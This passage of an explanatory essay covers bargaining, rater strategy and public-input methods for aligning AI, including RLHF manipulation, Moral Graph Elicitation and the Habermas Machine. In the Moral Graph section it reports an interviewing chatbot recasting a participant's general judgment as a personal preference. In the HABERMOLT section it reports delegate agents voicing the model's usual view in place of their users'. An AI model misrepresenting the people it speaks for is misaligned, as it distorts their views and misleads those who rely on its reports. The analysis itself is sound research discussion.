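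Levine and colleagues rule out coercion in making the agreement, but they measure each party's gains relative to its best outside option. If that option is poor because of an earlier injustice, the injustice will affect the result even if everyone negotiates honestly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss two broader tests. One, which they associate with Gauthier, is whether everyone benefits compared with a fair starting position. The other, from Rawls and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is whether the parties could justify the terms to one another as reasonable people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards the second, and want developers to be able to justify a system's standards to each person affected on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

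A fair starting point for the image panel is hard to identify. The illustrator could argue for the situation before the assistant existed, which was much like refusal. The shop owner could answer that photography took work from portrait painters, and photographers never had to compensate them. Choosing between these defaults requires deciding whether artists are entitled to refuse imitation. The illustrator and the shop owner can't settle this by negotiating, because the answer determines what each can bargain with. This is another reason to have people with no stake decide the question of consent first.

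If those people couldn't decide either, the company could announce that it would toss a coin between free imitation and refusal unless the panel agreed. Without a deal, each party would then score 5 on average. The licence would leave the illustrator 1 point better off and the shop owner 2, so both would have a reason to accept it. The non-commercial rule would leave the shop owner no better off. A coin toss would put both parties under the same pressure, but it treats the two extreme rules as equally defensible, which either side could dispute.

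### Rights that people may sell

Some critics object to any negotiation that treats rights as something to trade. The revised ideal already keeps basic rights out of bargaining, but people may give up many other rights for a price. A veto over imitation would make refusal the default, with scores of 9 for the illustrator and 1 for the shop owner. The ordinary licence would then fail because the illustrator scores it at only 6. If a licence with a much higher fee scored 10 for the illustrator and 3 for the shop owner, both would prefer it to refusal and could agree on it. With the original disagreement point of (3, 4), the shop owner would have turned it down.

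So a veto wouldn't necessarily prevent a deal, but the shop owner would have to pay more for one. It would also let each illustrator decide without setting a price for everyone else. A veto for copyright holders might not help this illustrator, though, because copyright generally protects particular works, not an artist's style.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) raises the deeper objection that a fair procedure may end in approval of values that fall below a basic moral standard, if the negotiators hold those values. For example, a group of users might all agree that the assistant should make humiliating pictures of a local teacher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that the teacher is also affected and would never agree. This is a good reply when the victim can take part, but it is weaker when the victims have learned to accept the same degrading values or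 when the organisers don't recognise them as affected. A company therefore needs some limits that no panel can negotiate away, and it has to justify them by argument rather than by agreement.

### Rent due at the end of the month

Poorer people tend to do badly in negotiations even if nobody cheats them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which two people divide a pie. One values every slice equally, while the other is cautious and gets less from each additional slice. The Nash solution gives the cautious person a third, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them about 38%. An illustrator who can't risk leaving with nothing is in a similar position, so either solution would reduce their share.

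Impatience has a similar effect. Suppose the illustrator and the shop owner take turns proposing how to split the value of a deal. Each round of delay makes the deal worth 20% less to the illustrator, who has rent to pay, and 5% less to the shop owner. In the standard model of such bargaining, the illustrator gets 21% if they make the first offer and 17% if the shop owner does.

The Nash formula can also give one party more weight than the other. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies this version to bargaining between humans and AI systems. As one side's bargaining power grows, the result approaches the largest share that side can get with the other still accepting. On the image panel, even a shop owner with all the bargaining power would get only the licence under the original disagreement point, because free imitation would leave the illustrator below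 3. A decent fallback would protect the illustrator here better than negotiating skill would.

A company could help by paying panel members for their time, so that nobody has to settle early to get back to work, and by choosing a default that doesn't ruin anyone. Illustrators could also negotiate together. Suppose the shop owner's $3 alternative was to have the assistant imitate another illustrator with a similar style, who allowed it for free. If both illustrators belonged to an association that refused free imitation, the shop owner would lose that alternative, and the fee under an equal split would rise from 50 cents to $2.

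The association would be threatening a joint refusal, so this would no longer be deliberative negotiation. It could still be an improvement by Mansbridge's other standard, because it would make the parties' power more equal. When one side depends heavily on a deal and the other doesn't, asking both to avoid threats mostly restrains the dependent side, which needs them more. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly argues that alignment depends on better ways to decide between competing interests and distribute authority, as well as on better algorithms.

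### Too many people for one table

The Nash solution becomes harder to use as the number of parties grows. With a million people, any rule that left one of them worse off than the default would fail, even if it greatly helped the other 999,999. Almost every rule for an AI system would leave someone worse off, so the default would stay in place. If a rule left one person exactly as well off as under the default, the product of the parties' gains would be zero, however much the others gained.

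The usual way around this is to have representatives negotiate for groups, but a group's average score can hide large differences between its members. If half of the illustrators score the licence at 10 and the other half at 2, the average is 6. The second half, perhaps beginners whose names nobody types, would be worse off than under the original default of 3. The illustrators' representative could accept the licence without noticing this.

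Virtual bargaining could include far more people than a meeting can. But a simulated beginner will object only if the model has information about what beginners stand to lose, and language models have not always judged compromises reliably. In the health department scenarios, GPT-4's choices favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people's did. But in the scenarios with only three values, when both formulas favoured the same proposal, GPT-4 did no better than chance unless the researchers described how to calculate the product. Newer models are far more capable, but they still need accurate information about the people they represent. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that AI agents negotiating for people will be prone to cooperation failures if they lack a shared understanding of values and norms.

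Levine and colleagues suggest having AI systems argue for different stakeholders, while keeping people involved through a human committee that accepts or rejects the bargain. For the image assistant, simulated negotiators could draft dozens of licences overnight, with different fees and different terms for beginners. The committee should then include some beginners, who could check whether their losses were described correctly in the draft and refuse it if they weren't.

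## Respondents who misstate what they want

People who choose a rule by comparing scores have to trust one another's scores. On the image panel, the licence won because the product of the two parties' gains was 9, against 4 for a rule that allowed only non-commercial imitation. The illustrator scored the licence at 6 and the non-commercial rule at 7. The illustrator could have made the non-commercial rule win by scoring the licence at only 4, which would have cut its product to 3. The Nash solution is therefore not strategyproof, because a strategyproof procedure is one in which nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

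### Exaggeration and disguise

Suppose the company sets the fee for each picture at the average of the figures its panel members name. The illustrator wants $3, the teacher $2 and the shop owner $1, so honest answers give a fee of $2. If the illustrator says $6 instead, the average rises to $3, the fee the illustrator wanted.

People have a reason to exaggerate when a larger stated interest carries more weight. Listeners can discount what they hear, but this hurts anyone who tells the truth. If listeners assume that everyone reports double their actual losses, an honest illustrator will seem to have lost half as much as they did.

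A procedure that forbids self-interest gives people a reason to disguise it. The illustrator gains nothing by overstating a loss that the procedure doesn't allow anyone to count, but may gain by presenting it as a worry about art students. Open debate limits this a little because speakers have to stay consistent, an effect Elster called the civilizing force of hypocrisy. A rater who works alone comparing chatbot replies gives no reasons, so disguise takes no effort. Even when told to answer for everyone, a self-interested rater can choose the reply that suits them.

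Disguise is also harder to detect. The company could check a claimed loss of $15,000 against tax returns, but no document shows whether someone sincerely worries about art students.

### Two raters who bury the winner

Standard training on human comparisons can reward raters for lying about what they want. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when developers pool comparisons from people who want different things, the learned scores rank the outputs in the same order as a Borda count. Under this voting rule, an option gets one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair of outputs equally often.

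Suppose five raters consider three replies. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. The two then pretend their ranking is B, C, A.

| Reply | Points if all are honest | Points if the two lie |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 | 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

If everyone answers honestly, A beats B by 8 points to 7. The two respondents who rank B first can't give it any more points, but they can take points from A by ranking it below C. B then wins 7 to 6. In paired comparisons, they would have to lie only when asked to choose between A and C.

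Even on the false ballots, A beats each of the other replies by three raters to two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes it as a known failure of the Borda count that it can reject an option that would win every head-to-head vote. If the other three raters retaliated by reporting the order A, C, B, then A would win with 6 points, but C would come second with 5, ahead of B with 4, although all five raters think C is the worst.

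Whether the lie helps the raters depends on how the developer uses the scores. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that chooses between two replies with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so the lower-scoring reply sometimes wins. The paper proves that, on average, this model serves each person exactly as well as a system that picks a rater at random for each question and follows that rater's choice. If honest raters always choose the reply they prefer, nobody can gain by lying to such a model. The two raters' lie would make it choose B over A more often, but also C over A, and the second change would hurt them more than the first would help.

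If the model gives only the top-scoring reply, C never appears and they lose nothing by lying. Developers train models to produce high-scoring outputs more often, which falls between these cases. The reassuring result also holds only if users ask the same mix of questions that the raters saw.

### One rater against ten

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model raters who want to influence what the trained system does. An output's value to a rater is a weighted sum of its features, such as accuracy and politeness, and each rater has their own weights. The developer gives each rater a fixed set of comparisons and wants the system to behave in the way raters value most on average. A rater can answer honestly, according to their real weights, or strategically, as if they had different ones.

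Raters can exaggerate the strength of their preferences even though they only tick boxes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who mildly prefers A will sometimes choose B. By choosing A every time, they can appear to care far more than they do.

The simplest example from Kleine Buening and colleagues applies to the image panel. One rule scores ½ for cheapness and ½ for protecting artists, and another scores ¾ and 0. The shop owner cares only about cheapness and the illustrator only about protection. If both are honest, the first rule wins with a total of 1 to the second's ¾, and each of them gets ½. But the shop owner can pretend to dislike protection as much as they like cheapness. The first rule then appears to be worth 0 to the shop owner, so its total falls to ½ and the second rule wins, giving the shop owner ¾ and the illustrator 0.

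A single rater can do much worse damage. Suppose ten raters each give accuracy a weight of 1, and nobody can report a weight above 10. An eleventh rater would benefit very slightly from an inaccurate output that happens to be full of exclamation marks. Nobody cares about exclamation marks, but if the eleventh rater claims to give them a weight of 10, this can just outweigh the other ten raters together. Those ten then lose nearly everything they wanted, for a very small gain to the eleventh.

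Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that this can happen with a recent method that estimates each rater's weights and maximises the total. The manipulation depends on the other ten reporting their mild preferences honestly, though each could have claimed a weight of 10 as well. A method that tries to do as well as possible by the worst-off rater can also be manipulated.

### What it costs to make lying pointless

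Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that with k raters, any method that prevents all such lies (a "strategyproof" method) can produce a result only 1/k as good as the best one available, however much data the developer collects. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s. If people may have any preferences and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use chance is to let one particular person decide.

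Suppose one of five raters always decides. That rater values option A at 1 and option B at just under 1, while the other four value A at almost 0 and B at 1. The system adopts A, which is worth about 1 in total, even though B would have been worth almost 5. A developer could avoid having a dictator by letting only two fixed options win, but everyone might consider both nearly worthless.

These are worst cases. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that picking the decider at random is also strategyproof and gives everyone some influence. But this method can waste almost all of the possible benefit if a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly want the opposite. The loss was limited when they applied the method to real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems, because those disagreements were less lopsided. A dispute between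 a few illustrators who could lose their living and many customers who could save a few dollars is closer to the case where the loss is large.

### Taking the middle answer

The panel could make its fee harder to manipulate by using the median of the three figures instead of the average. The illustrator would gain nothing by saying $6, because the middle figure would still be $2, and naming less than $2 would only lower it. With the median, nobody can gain by lying if each person likes a fee less the further it is from the one they actually want.

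Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to training. Their method estimates each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons and allows a margin of error around each estimate. For each feature, it takes the median of the raters' weights. It then chooses the behaviour that would do best if the errors were as unfavourable as possible.

Raters can still gain a little by lying, because an estimation error can turn a negative median positive. The limit on this gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons would halve that limit.

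The method relies on demanding assumptions. The developer has to know which features matter, and raters must value outputs by a simple weighted sum of those features. Each rater's comparisons must also be informative about every way the system might end up behaving.

The developer must also be able to set each feature independently of the others. For the image panel, if one rule scores ¾ for cheapness and another scores ½ for protecting artists, there must be a single rule that achieves both scores. The shop owner and the illustrator would gladly accept that rule, so the assumption removes their conflict. The assumption still allows people to want opposite things from a single feature, such as a more or less formal tone.

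Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that with enough raters and data, the method approaches the best average result. Their proof treats the median weight as close to the average, which is wrong when stakes are lopsided. In the example where 60 people each gain one unit and 40 each lose five, the median is a gain of 1 but the average is a loss of 1.4, so the median method would adopt the rule despite the average loss.

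### Paying for the truth

Developers could use money to make lying unprofitable. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of training a model. Without extra charges, a group can nearly always gain by understating how much it likes the outputs it likes least. Sun and colleagues propose charging each group for the loss its participation causes the others, which economists call a VCG payment.

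Suppose a licence is worth $300 to a group of illustrators, and free imitation is worth $250 to a group of shop owners. The licence wins, and the illustrators pay $250, because that is what the shop owners lose. If the licence were worth only $200 to the illustrators, they could still win by claiming $300, but they would pay $250 for something worth $200.

Sun and colleagues tested the charge in simulations where one group wanted a harmless chatbot and the other a funny one. Exaggeration helped a group only when there was no charge. But the simulations used programs in place of people, and the theory assumes that groups can put a money value on a model's behaviour and pay accordingly. That assumption might fail for an illustrator who badly needs the licence but can't afford $250.

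*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes imposing costs on individual raters, and suggests that an agency could do this through taxes or an AI company by adjusting their pay. Members of the public who volunteer for a panel would be unlikely to agree to pay for giving their opinions.

Rewarding honest answers is more practical, but the developer has to recognise them. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that comparisons of chatbot replies usually have no "true label", because raters may legitimately differ. Peer prediction is meant to work without one, by paying raters according to how their answers correlate with other people's.

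Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, 2025) found that existing peer prediction schemes need strong assumptions to keep raters truthful if raters care about more than their average payment. For example, someone who gets a bonus only above a certain score may do better with a risky lie than with the truth, even if the truth has a higher average score. Zhang and colleagues offer a scheme for yes-or-no answers that avoids this problem. But peer prediction generally assumes that raters care about their pay and not about what the model does, and a 50-cent bonus won't persuade an illustrator to answer honestly if her answers would help train a model that does similar work for free.

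Other bonuses reward only attention. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a test with 90 workers on Prolific, an online research platform. They could earn a bonus worth half their base pay by correctly answering check questions with near-certain answers. A tax adviser who answered these correctly could collect the bonus even while voting against every reply that gave good tax advice.

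### Whether real raters behave like this

There is little evidence that respondents misstate what they want. The research on strategic raters is mostly mathematics and simulation, and nobody seems to have published an experiment in which paid raters misreported their preferences to make an AI system serve their own interests.

People adapt to algorithms that learn from them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a specially built music player. Those told that the algorithm learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it learned mainly from listening time. People also behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations at the end. In a later survey, nearly half said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting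 too many similar ones. But these listeners were trying to improve their own recommendations, which did not harm anyone else.

The ultimatum game experiments by Treiman and colleagues come closer, because players changed their choices to train an AI that would deal with other people. But they kept doing this after the researchers told them their choices no longer trained it, according to WashU Arts & Sciences. This looks more like habit than strategy. The three researchers didn't ask about players' motives, and one of them, Kool, told WashU that the players may not have been thinking about future consequences.

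Most raters also lack the information they would need to lie effectively. The two who buried A had to know roughly how the other three would vote and how the developer would combine the answers. But giving a false answer takes only a second, and an illustrator with $15,000 at stake and one chance in 1,000 of changing the result would gain $15 on average by lying. The risk is probably greatest in public consultations, where participants know the rules and a trade association can tell its members how to vote.

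### Honest raters and a strategic organiser

Whoever assigns the questions can influence a model even if every rater is honest. In an example from *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026), Alice is more likely than Bob to call health answers unsafe, and Bob is more likely than Alice to call political answers unsafe. An organiser who wants a cautious model can give Alice a health answer and Bob a political one, or swap them to get a more permissive model. Alice and Bob each judge one answer either way, so a count of who took part would not reveal the difference.

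Liu and colleagues tested whether choosing who rates which items can change a model's judgments. Working with existing safety ratings of chatbot replies, they used people's past ratings to decide which replies each person would judge next. In one test, the share of replies that the trained model flagged as unsafe was 63 percentage points higher than when assignments ignored past ratings. In three other tests, the increase was between 5 and 9 points, and only one of those increases was clearly above zero. With ratings of road hazards in videos, they could steer a model's scores up or down. The effect was smaller when some assignments were set by a rule that ignored past ratings.

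An image company could send its questions about imitation to the illustrators it expected to be lenient, then truthfully report how many it had consulted. A strategyproof rule would not prevent this, because nobody would have misreported anything.

### Honest answers to a different question

Mechanism design, the branch of economics behind these methods, assumes that people are self-interested. If people lie, the designer changes the rules until lying no longer benefits them. Deliberative theorists ask people to be sincere even when lying would benefit them. Mansbridge and colleagues count lying as a form of coercive power. Participants also can't learn from one another if they can't believe what the others say.

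People can still gain by lying in the discussion before a strategyproof vote. Under the median rule, the illustrator can't raise the fee by naming $6, but could tell the teacher that commissions have fallen by 80% when they have fallen by only 40%. If this persuades the teacher to name $2.75 instead of $2, the fee rises to $2.75.

Honest votes can be entirely selfish. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, since voting against the option you want can only make it less likely to win. But a majority of 60 people could still use such a vote to impose losses on the other 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine something similar with a college admissions chatbot that learns from its customers' ratings. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. From their honest ratings, the chatbot learns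 to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and leaves poorer students without information they need to pay for college.

A strategyproof rule may even encourage false answers if the company asks respondents to judge which option would be best for everyone. A shop owner who cares only about costs will do best by naming free imitation, even if they believe the licence would be better for everyone. An economist would call this an honest report, because free imitation is what the shop owner wants, but it is a false answer to the company's question. Someone with mixed motives would give an answer that reflects both their own interests and their judgment of what is best for everyone, although the company asked only for the judgment.

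Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a way to detect some mixtures in a group's answers by training a program to give each output a range of scores instead of one. They tried it on ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one version, the outputs accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but 53% when the researchers combined the two sets. A developer could use this method to find questions on which raters disagree, but could not tell from a wide range of scores whether the raters had different interests or different principles.

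A strategyproof rule makes it unnecessary to remove people's interests only when the company wants to learn what those interests are. Such a rule could work well for choosing a fee within a range that people without a stake had already judged fair. Illustrators and shop owners could each name the figure that suited them, and the company could take the median. The company would have to give the two trades equal weight, since with two shop owners and one illustrator, the median would always be a shop owner's figure.

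## What current methods of public input do with interests

Illustrators and shop owners can each name the fee that suits them only if the company asks for it. The best-known experiments in public input on AI have asked for other things, usually rules or values. Most have also left people to decide whether to answer for themselves or for everyone.

### Voting on rules for a chatbot

The web page for Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public voted on principles for a chatbot, began "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" The researchers asked "What rules should our AI follow?" and said they wanted the chatbot to behave "in line with the public's values". This wording leans towards asking people to judge what is best for everyone. But someone could vote for "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible" just because they are a user who wants help, and the researchers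 did not instruct people to set such interests aside.

The vote did not record what participants stood to gain or lose either. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 people to match the US adult population by age, gender, income and region, but did not use this information when they analysed the votes, because they wanted to protect participants' privacy and avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. This reduced spam, but it excluded people who had not followed the news about chatbots, even if they might lose work to them.

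To choose among the 275 statements that remained after moderation, the researchers used a program that sorted voters into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that did. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to get into the constitution, so 85% support in both groups was roughly enough, but 100% in one and 70% in the other was not. Like the Nash product, this scoring method favours options that offer something to both sides.

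However, each side was a group of people who voted alike, and people with the same stake may be spread across both. Suppose illustrators make up 5% of each side and all vote against a rule that everyone else supports. The rule scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes easily. The formula protects a large group with distinctive opinions much better than a small trade with a lot to lose.

The method mostly left out issues on which the two groups disagreed. The researchers dropped a statement that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support in both groups. They also added each successful principle independently and did not specify what the model should do when two of them conflicted. A model trained this way could have principles in favour of both creativity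 and respect, but no guidance from the public on whether to imitate a living artist.

The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well at mathematics and language. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one clause from that constitution to train a model it released.

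### An interview that changed the question

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman thought such principles were too vague, so in 2024 they tried Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a chatbot interviews people about their values. They recruited 500 Americans, who each chose one of three difficult requests to ChatGPT. The requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons used by the rioters of January 6, 2021. The chatbot opened with "Help us figure out how ChatGPT should respond to questions like this one" and asked what the response should take into account.

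The method asked people to think about how to help a stranger. This differs from asking what would suit them, and somewhat from asking what would be right for everyone. The chatbot then asked about choices in their own lives and what they had paid attention to when making them. From the answers it wrote a "values card", a short list of things to attend to in such a situation. The list left out anything that mattered only as a means to an end. An illustrator who said "I need the commissions to pay my rent" would probably have had to explain what deeper value the rent served. In this respect the method has something in common with the classic ideal of deliberation.

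Klingefjord and colleagues published a transcript in which the chatbot conducting the interview changed the question halfway through. A Christian participant opposed to abortion received a card saying that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this would encourage Muslims and Buddhists to follow what the participant considered false religions. The chatbot replied that the card was about the participant's own values and asked whether it was accurate "if we focus on your interactions with ChatGPT". The participant answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians."

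The participant had judged how ChatGPT should treat everyone, and the chatbot turned this into a preference about how ChatGPT should treat the participant. The card then went into a collection meant to guide answers to other people. Later readers of the card would not know that its author had rejected it as a general rule.

Participants compared values by reading stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, then saying whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the second value ranked above the first in that context. This asked participants for a judgment rather than a preference, but GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, which may have encouraged people to agree. The researchers left out the roughly 4% of conflicts they could not resolve this way. They rejected bargaining because it requires people to exchange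 too much information to work for large groups, and they conceded that their method cannot resolve conflicts in which one side must lose.

Participants liked the process, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. The 2024 trial ended before any model was trained, though Klingefjord and two colleagues were then preparing to train one on a larger set of values. All three later contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment*, which extends the approach from AI models to institutions.

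### Whether experience counts as expertise or interest

Klingefjord and colleagues report that the values of people with direct experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top. Their evidence comes mainly from one value, "Informed Autonomy". They used a language model to find 60 interviews in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. These interviews produced 20 values, and "Informed Autonomy" was the most common, coming up in 22% of the interviews (about 13).

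This value climbed the ranking as the researchers added more participants' comparisons. They used PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, which gives a value more credit for beating others that have done well. When they simply counted votes, the value slipped slightly, so the result depends partly on the formula.

It also leaves out what happened to the other 19 values. The Christian participant in the transcript had once feared being pregnant and said they would have had an abortion, so they seem to have had relevant experience too. Their card on religious adherence lost to one about personal growth anchored in faith. Direct experience led people to different values, and only some of those values did well.

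Someone who has faced the decision probably has more expertise in which advice helps and which only frightens people. They may also have an interest, such as wanting such advice for themselves in future or wanting others to approve of a choice they have already made. Success with other voters is some evidence of expertise, because most of those voters would not share the interest. But voters may have liked "Informed Autonomy" because it fitted what they already believed.

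Comparing people who have the same experience but different stakes would help to separate the influence of knowledge from that of interest. A retired illustrator knows what commissions pay but no longer depends on them. If retired and working illustrators agreed that imitation does serious harm, their shared knowledge would explain the agreement better than the working illustrators' need for income, although loyalty to the trade could also play a part. The abortion question is easier than the image panel's in one respect, because good advice to one person doesn't disadvantage other users. On the image panel, the illustrator's knowledge and interest both favour a rule that the shop owner would have to pay for.

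### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Other researchers have asked groups to agree on a text. The Habermas Machine uses language models to try to find a statement that people with different opinions can endorse. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain how it worked in experiments with groups of up to five people in the UK, published in 2024.

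1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?", with reasons.
2. One language model uses the opinions to write a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank these statements.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head comparisons, and shows the group the leading statements.
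5. The participants rank these themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write and select revised statements. The participants rank those too, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The question asks for a view on public policy but doesn't specify whether people should consider their own interests. If it concerns the voting age, the parent of a 15-year-old and someone whose party expects to gain young voters could both write about fairness. People can mention in their opinions what they would gain or lose, but the procedure has no separate step for stating it.

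Participants tended to prefer the machine's statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) puts this preference at just over 56%, from a project with more than 5,700 participants. Groups were also less divided afterwards, and revised statements won more approval than first drafts. The first drafts reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave the minority extra weight. That could help an outnumbered illustrator, but it would help any minority, including one defending an unfair advantage.

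The participants never talked to one another. Tessler and colleagues think this may make people more candid, because they don't have to worry about what the others think of them. The shop owner would learn about the illustrator's lost commissions only if the machine included them in the group's statement. It probably wouldn't, because everyone has to endorse the statement and the losses are one person's.

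### Common ground and buried conflict

Tessler and colleagues use "common ground" to mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they do not deeply believe them. A group might find that it shares a value, or it might agree only on what it disagrees about. People could also accept an outcome because the process was fair, even if they dislike it. Tessler and colleagues intend the statement as a starting point for further discussion, negotiation or a vote, and say it should not be a binding policy.

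Zaghouani summarises several critics who worry that a system built to maximise agreement can hide conflict, producing shallow agreement that ignores clashes of values. They also worry that readers of its statements cannot tell whose views shaped which words. One of these critics, Volpe (2025), argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to aim at consensus.

This could happen on the image panel. Suppose the machine has three candidate statements: that the assistant should never imitate living artists, that it should imitate anyone for free, and that it should "respect artists while supporting small businesses".

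| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator | Never imitate | Respect and support | Imitate for free |
| Shop owner | Imitate for free | Respect and support | Never imitate |
| Teacher | Respect and support | Never imitate | Imitate for free |

The vague statement beats each of the others by two votes to one, so it wins under the Schulze method. Neither person with a stake ranked it first, and it doesn't specify what the assistant should do when someone types the illustrator's name. A company could publish it as the panel's agreed view and then do whatever it liked.

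The objection applies more to how people use the result than to how the designers describe it. "We agree that artists matter, but disagree about whether they can refuse imitation" would also count as common ground and would be a good agenda for a negotiation. But a machine that selects statements by predicted approval will produce it only if the members would rank it above a more comfortable one. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that with much larger groups, optimising for endorsement might lead to short, bland statements. They also note that the system assumes people state their opinions sincerely.

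Zaghouani proposes that every group statement include a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved, along with at least one criticism from a minority. Participants could trace each phrase to the contributions behind it and challenge any that misrepresent them. The design has not yet been tested, and it concerns conflicts of values. For the image panel, the line should also name the conflict of interests, for example that each extra dollar on the fee goes from shop owners to illustrators.

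### Sending a delegate

Reading and criticising statements takes time, so Low, Duys and colleagues built a platform, described in *HABERMOLT* (2026), where AI agents do it for people. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written record of the user's views. It can then join discussions while the user is away. In each discussion, the agent writes an opinion for the user, ranks the proposed group statements and sometimes proposes one of its own. The platform combines the rankings by the Schulze method and recalculates the winner whenever an agent joins or a user corrects something.

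By the time of the report, 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from their records alone were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649), on a scale where 1 is the closest match in meaning. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that an agent without specific instructions may report the language model's usual view instead of its user's.

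Users rarely catch such mistakes. They can edit anything their agent has written, and they get a weekly email with an action to check, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform had ever revised an opinion.

Low and colleagues also worried that an agent which both writes and ranks statements would write to win rather than to represent its user. They compared the platform's method with nine others on ten discussions, using two language models as judges. Both judges rated the platform's statements the most representative, so the worry may have been exaggerated. But they rated those statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 on whether they were specific enough to act on. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. One judge rated that model's statements as poorly representative, while the other rated them nearly as representative as the platform's. It is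 therefore uncertain how much representation a group must give up to get a usable rule.

Whether a delegate should argue for its user's interest depends on what the discussion is for. In a negotiation over the artists' fee, an illustrator's agent should seek a good price, as a human representative would. The illustrator could set limits in advance, such as a minimum of two dollars. If the agent accepted less because another agent had made a moving case for small shops, it would be giving away the illustrator's money.

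If the discussion is about whether artists have a right to refuse imitation, the agent should report what the illustrator thinks is right for everyone. Delegation is much weaker here because the illustrator might change their mind after hearing the shop owner, and the agent can only guess whether they would. Low and colleagues recognise that when agents deliberate in their users' absence, much of the change that deliberation is supposed to bring about happens among the agents, if it happens at all.

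An agent can report its user's stake in a question more safely than its user's judgment. The user can check a fact like "My user earns half their income from commissions" once, and the agent can use it in many discussions. An opinion on artists' rights may have come from the language model rather than the user. The agent could record stakes and judgments separately, and label each contribution as either the user's interest or the user's view of what is right. Otherwise, agents that argue for their users' advantage could benefit them at the expense of people whose agents had considered everyone's interests.

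### What companies do with the answers

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a later, larger exercise, in which OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with the Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with it, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response to the disagreements. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in such methods to help keep humanity in control of how people use AI and how AI behaves.

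Comparing people's views with an existing document makes it easier to see what a consultation changed. But overall agreement can hide a conflict of interests. If 950 of 1,000 people agree with a rule, the other 50 could be dissenters with no shared stake in it, or they could be everyone in the survey whose work the rule affects. The company can't tell which unless it knows what respondents stand to gain or lose.

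Other developers have also consulted the public. Ovadya and colleagues list Meta's Community Forums, Google DeepMind's STELA project and an OpenAI grant programme that supported the trial of Moral Graph Elicitation. They propose a scale for how much power a developer gives up. At level 0 the developer decides alone, and at level 1 the public's answers inform its decision. At level 2 it adopts the public's decision unless it uses a veto under rules set in advance, and at level 3 the public's decision is binding. At level 4 the public process starts automatically when certain conditions arise, and at level 5 the public also controls how the process works.

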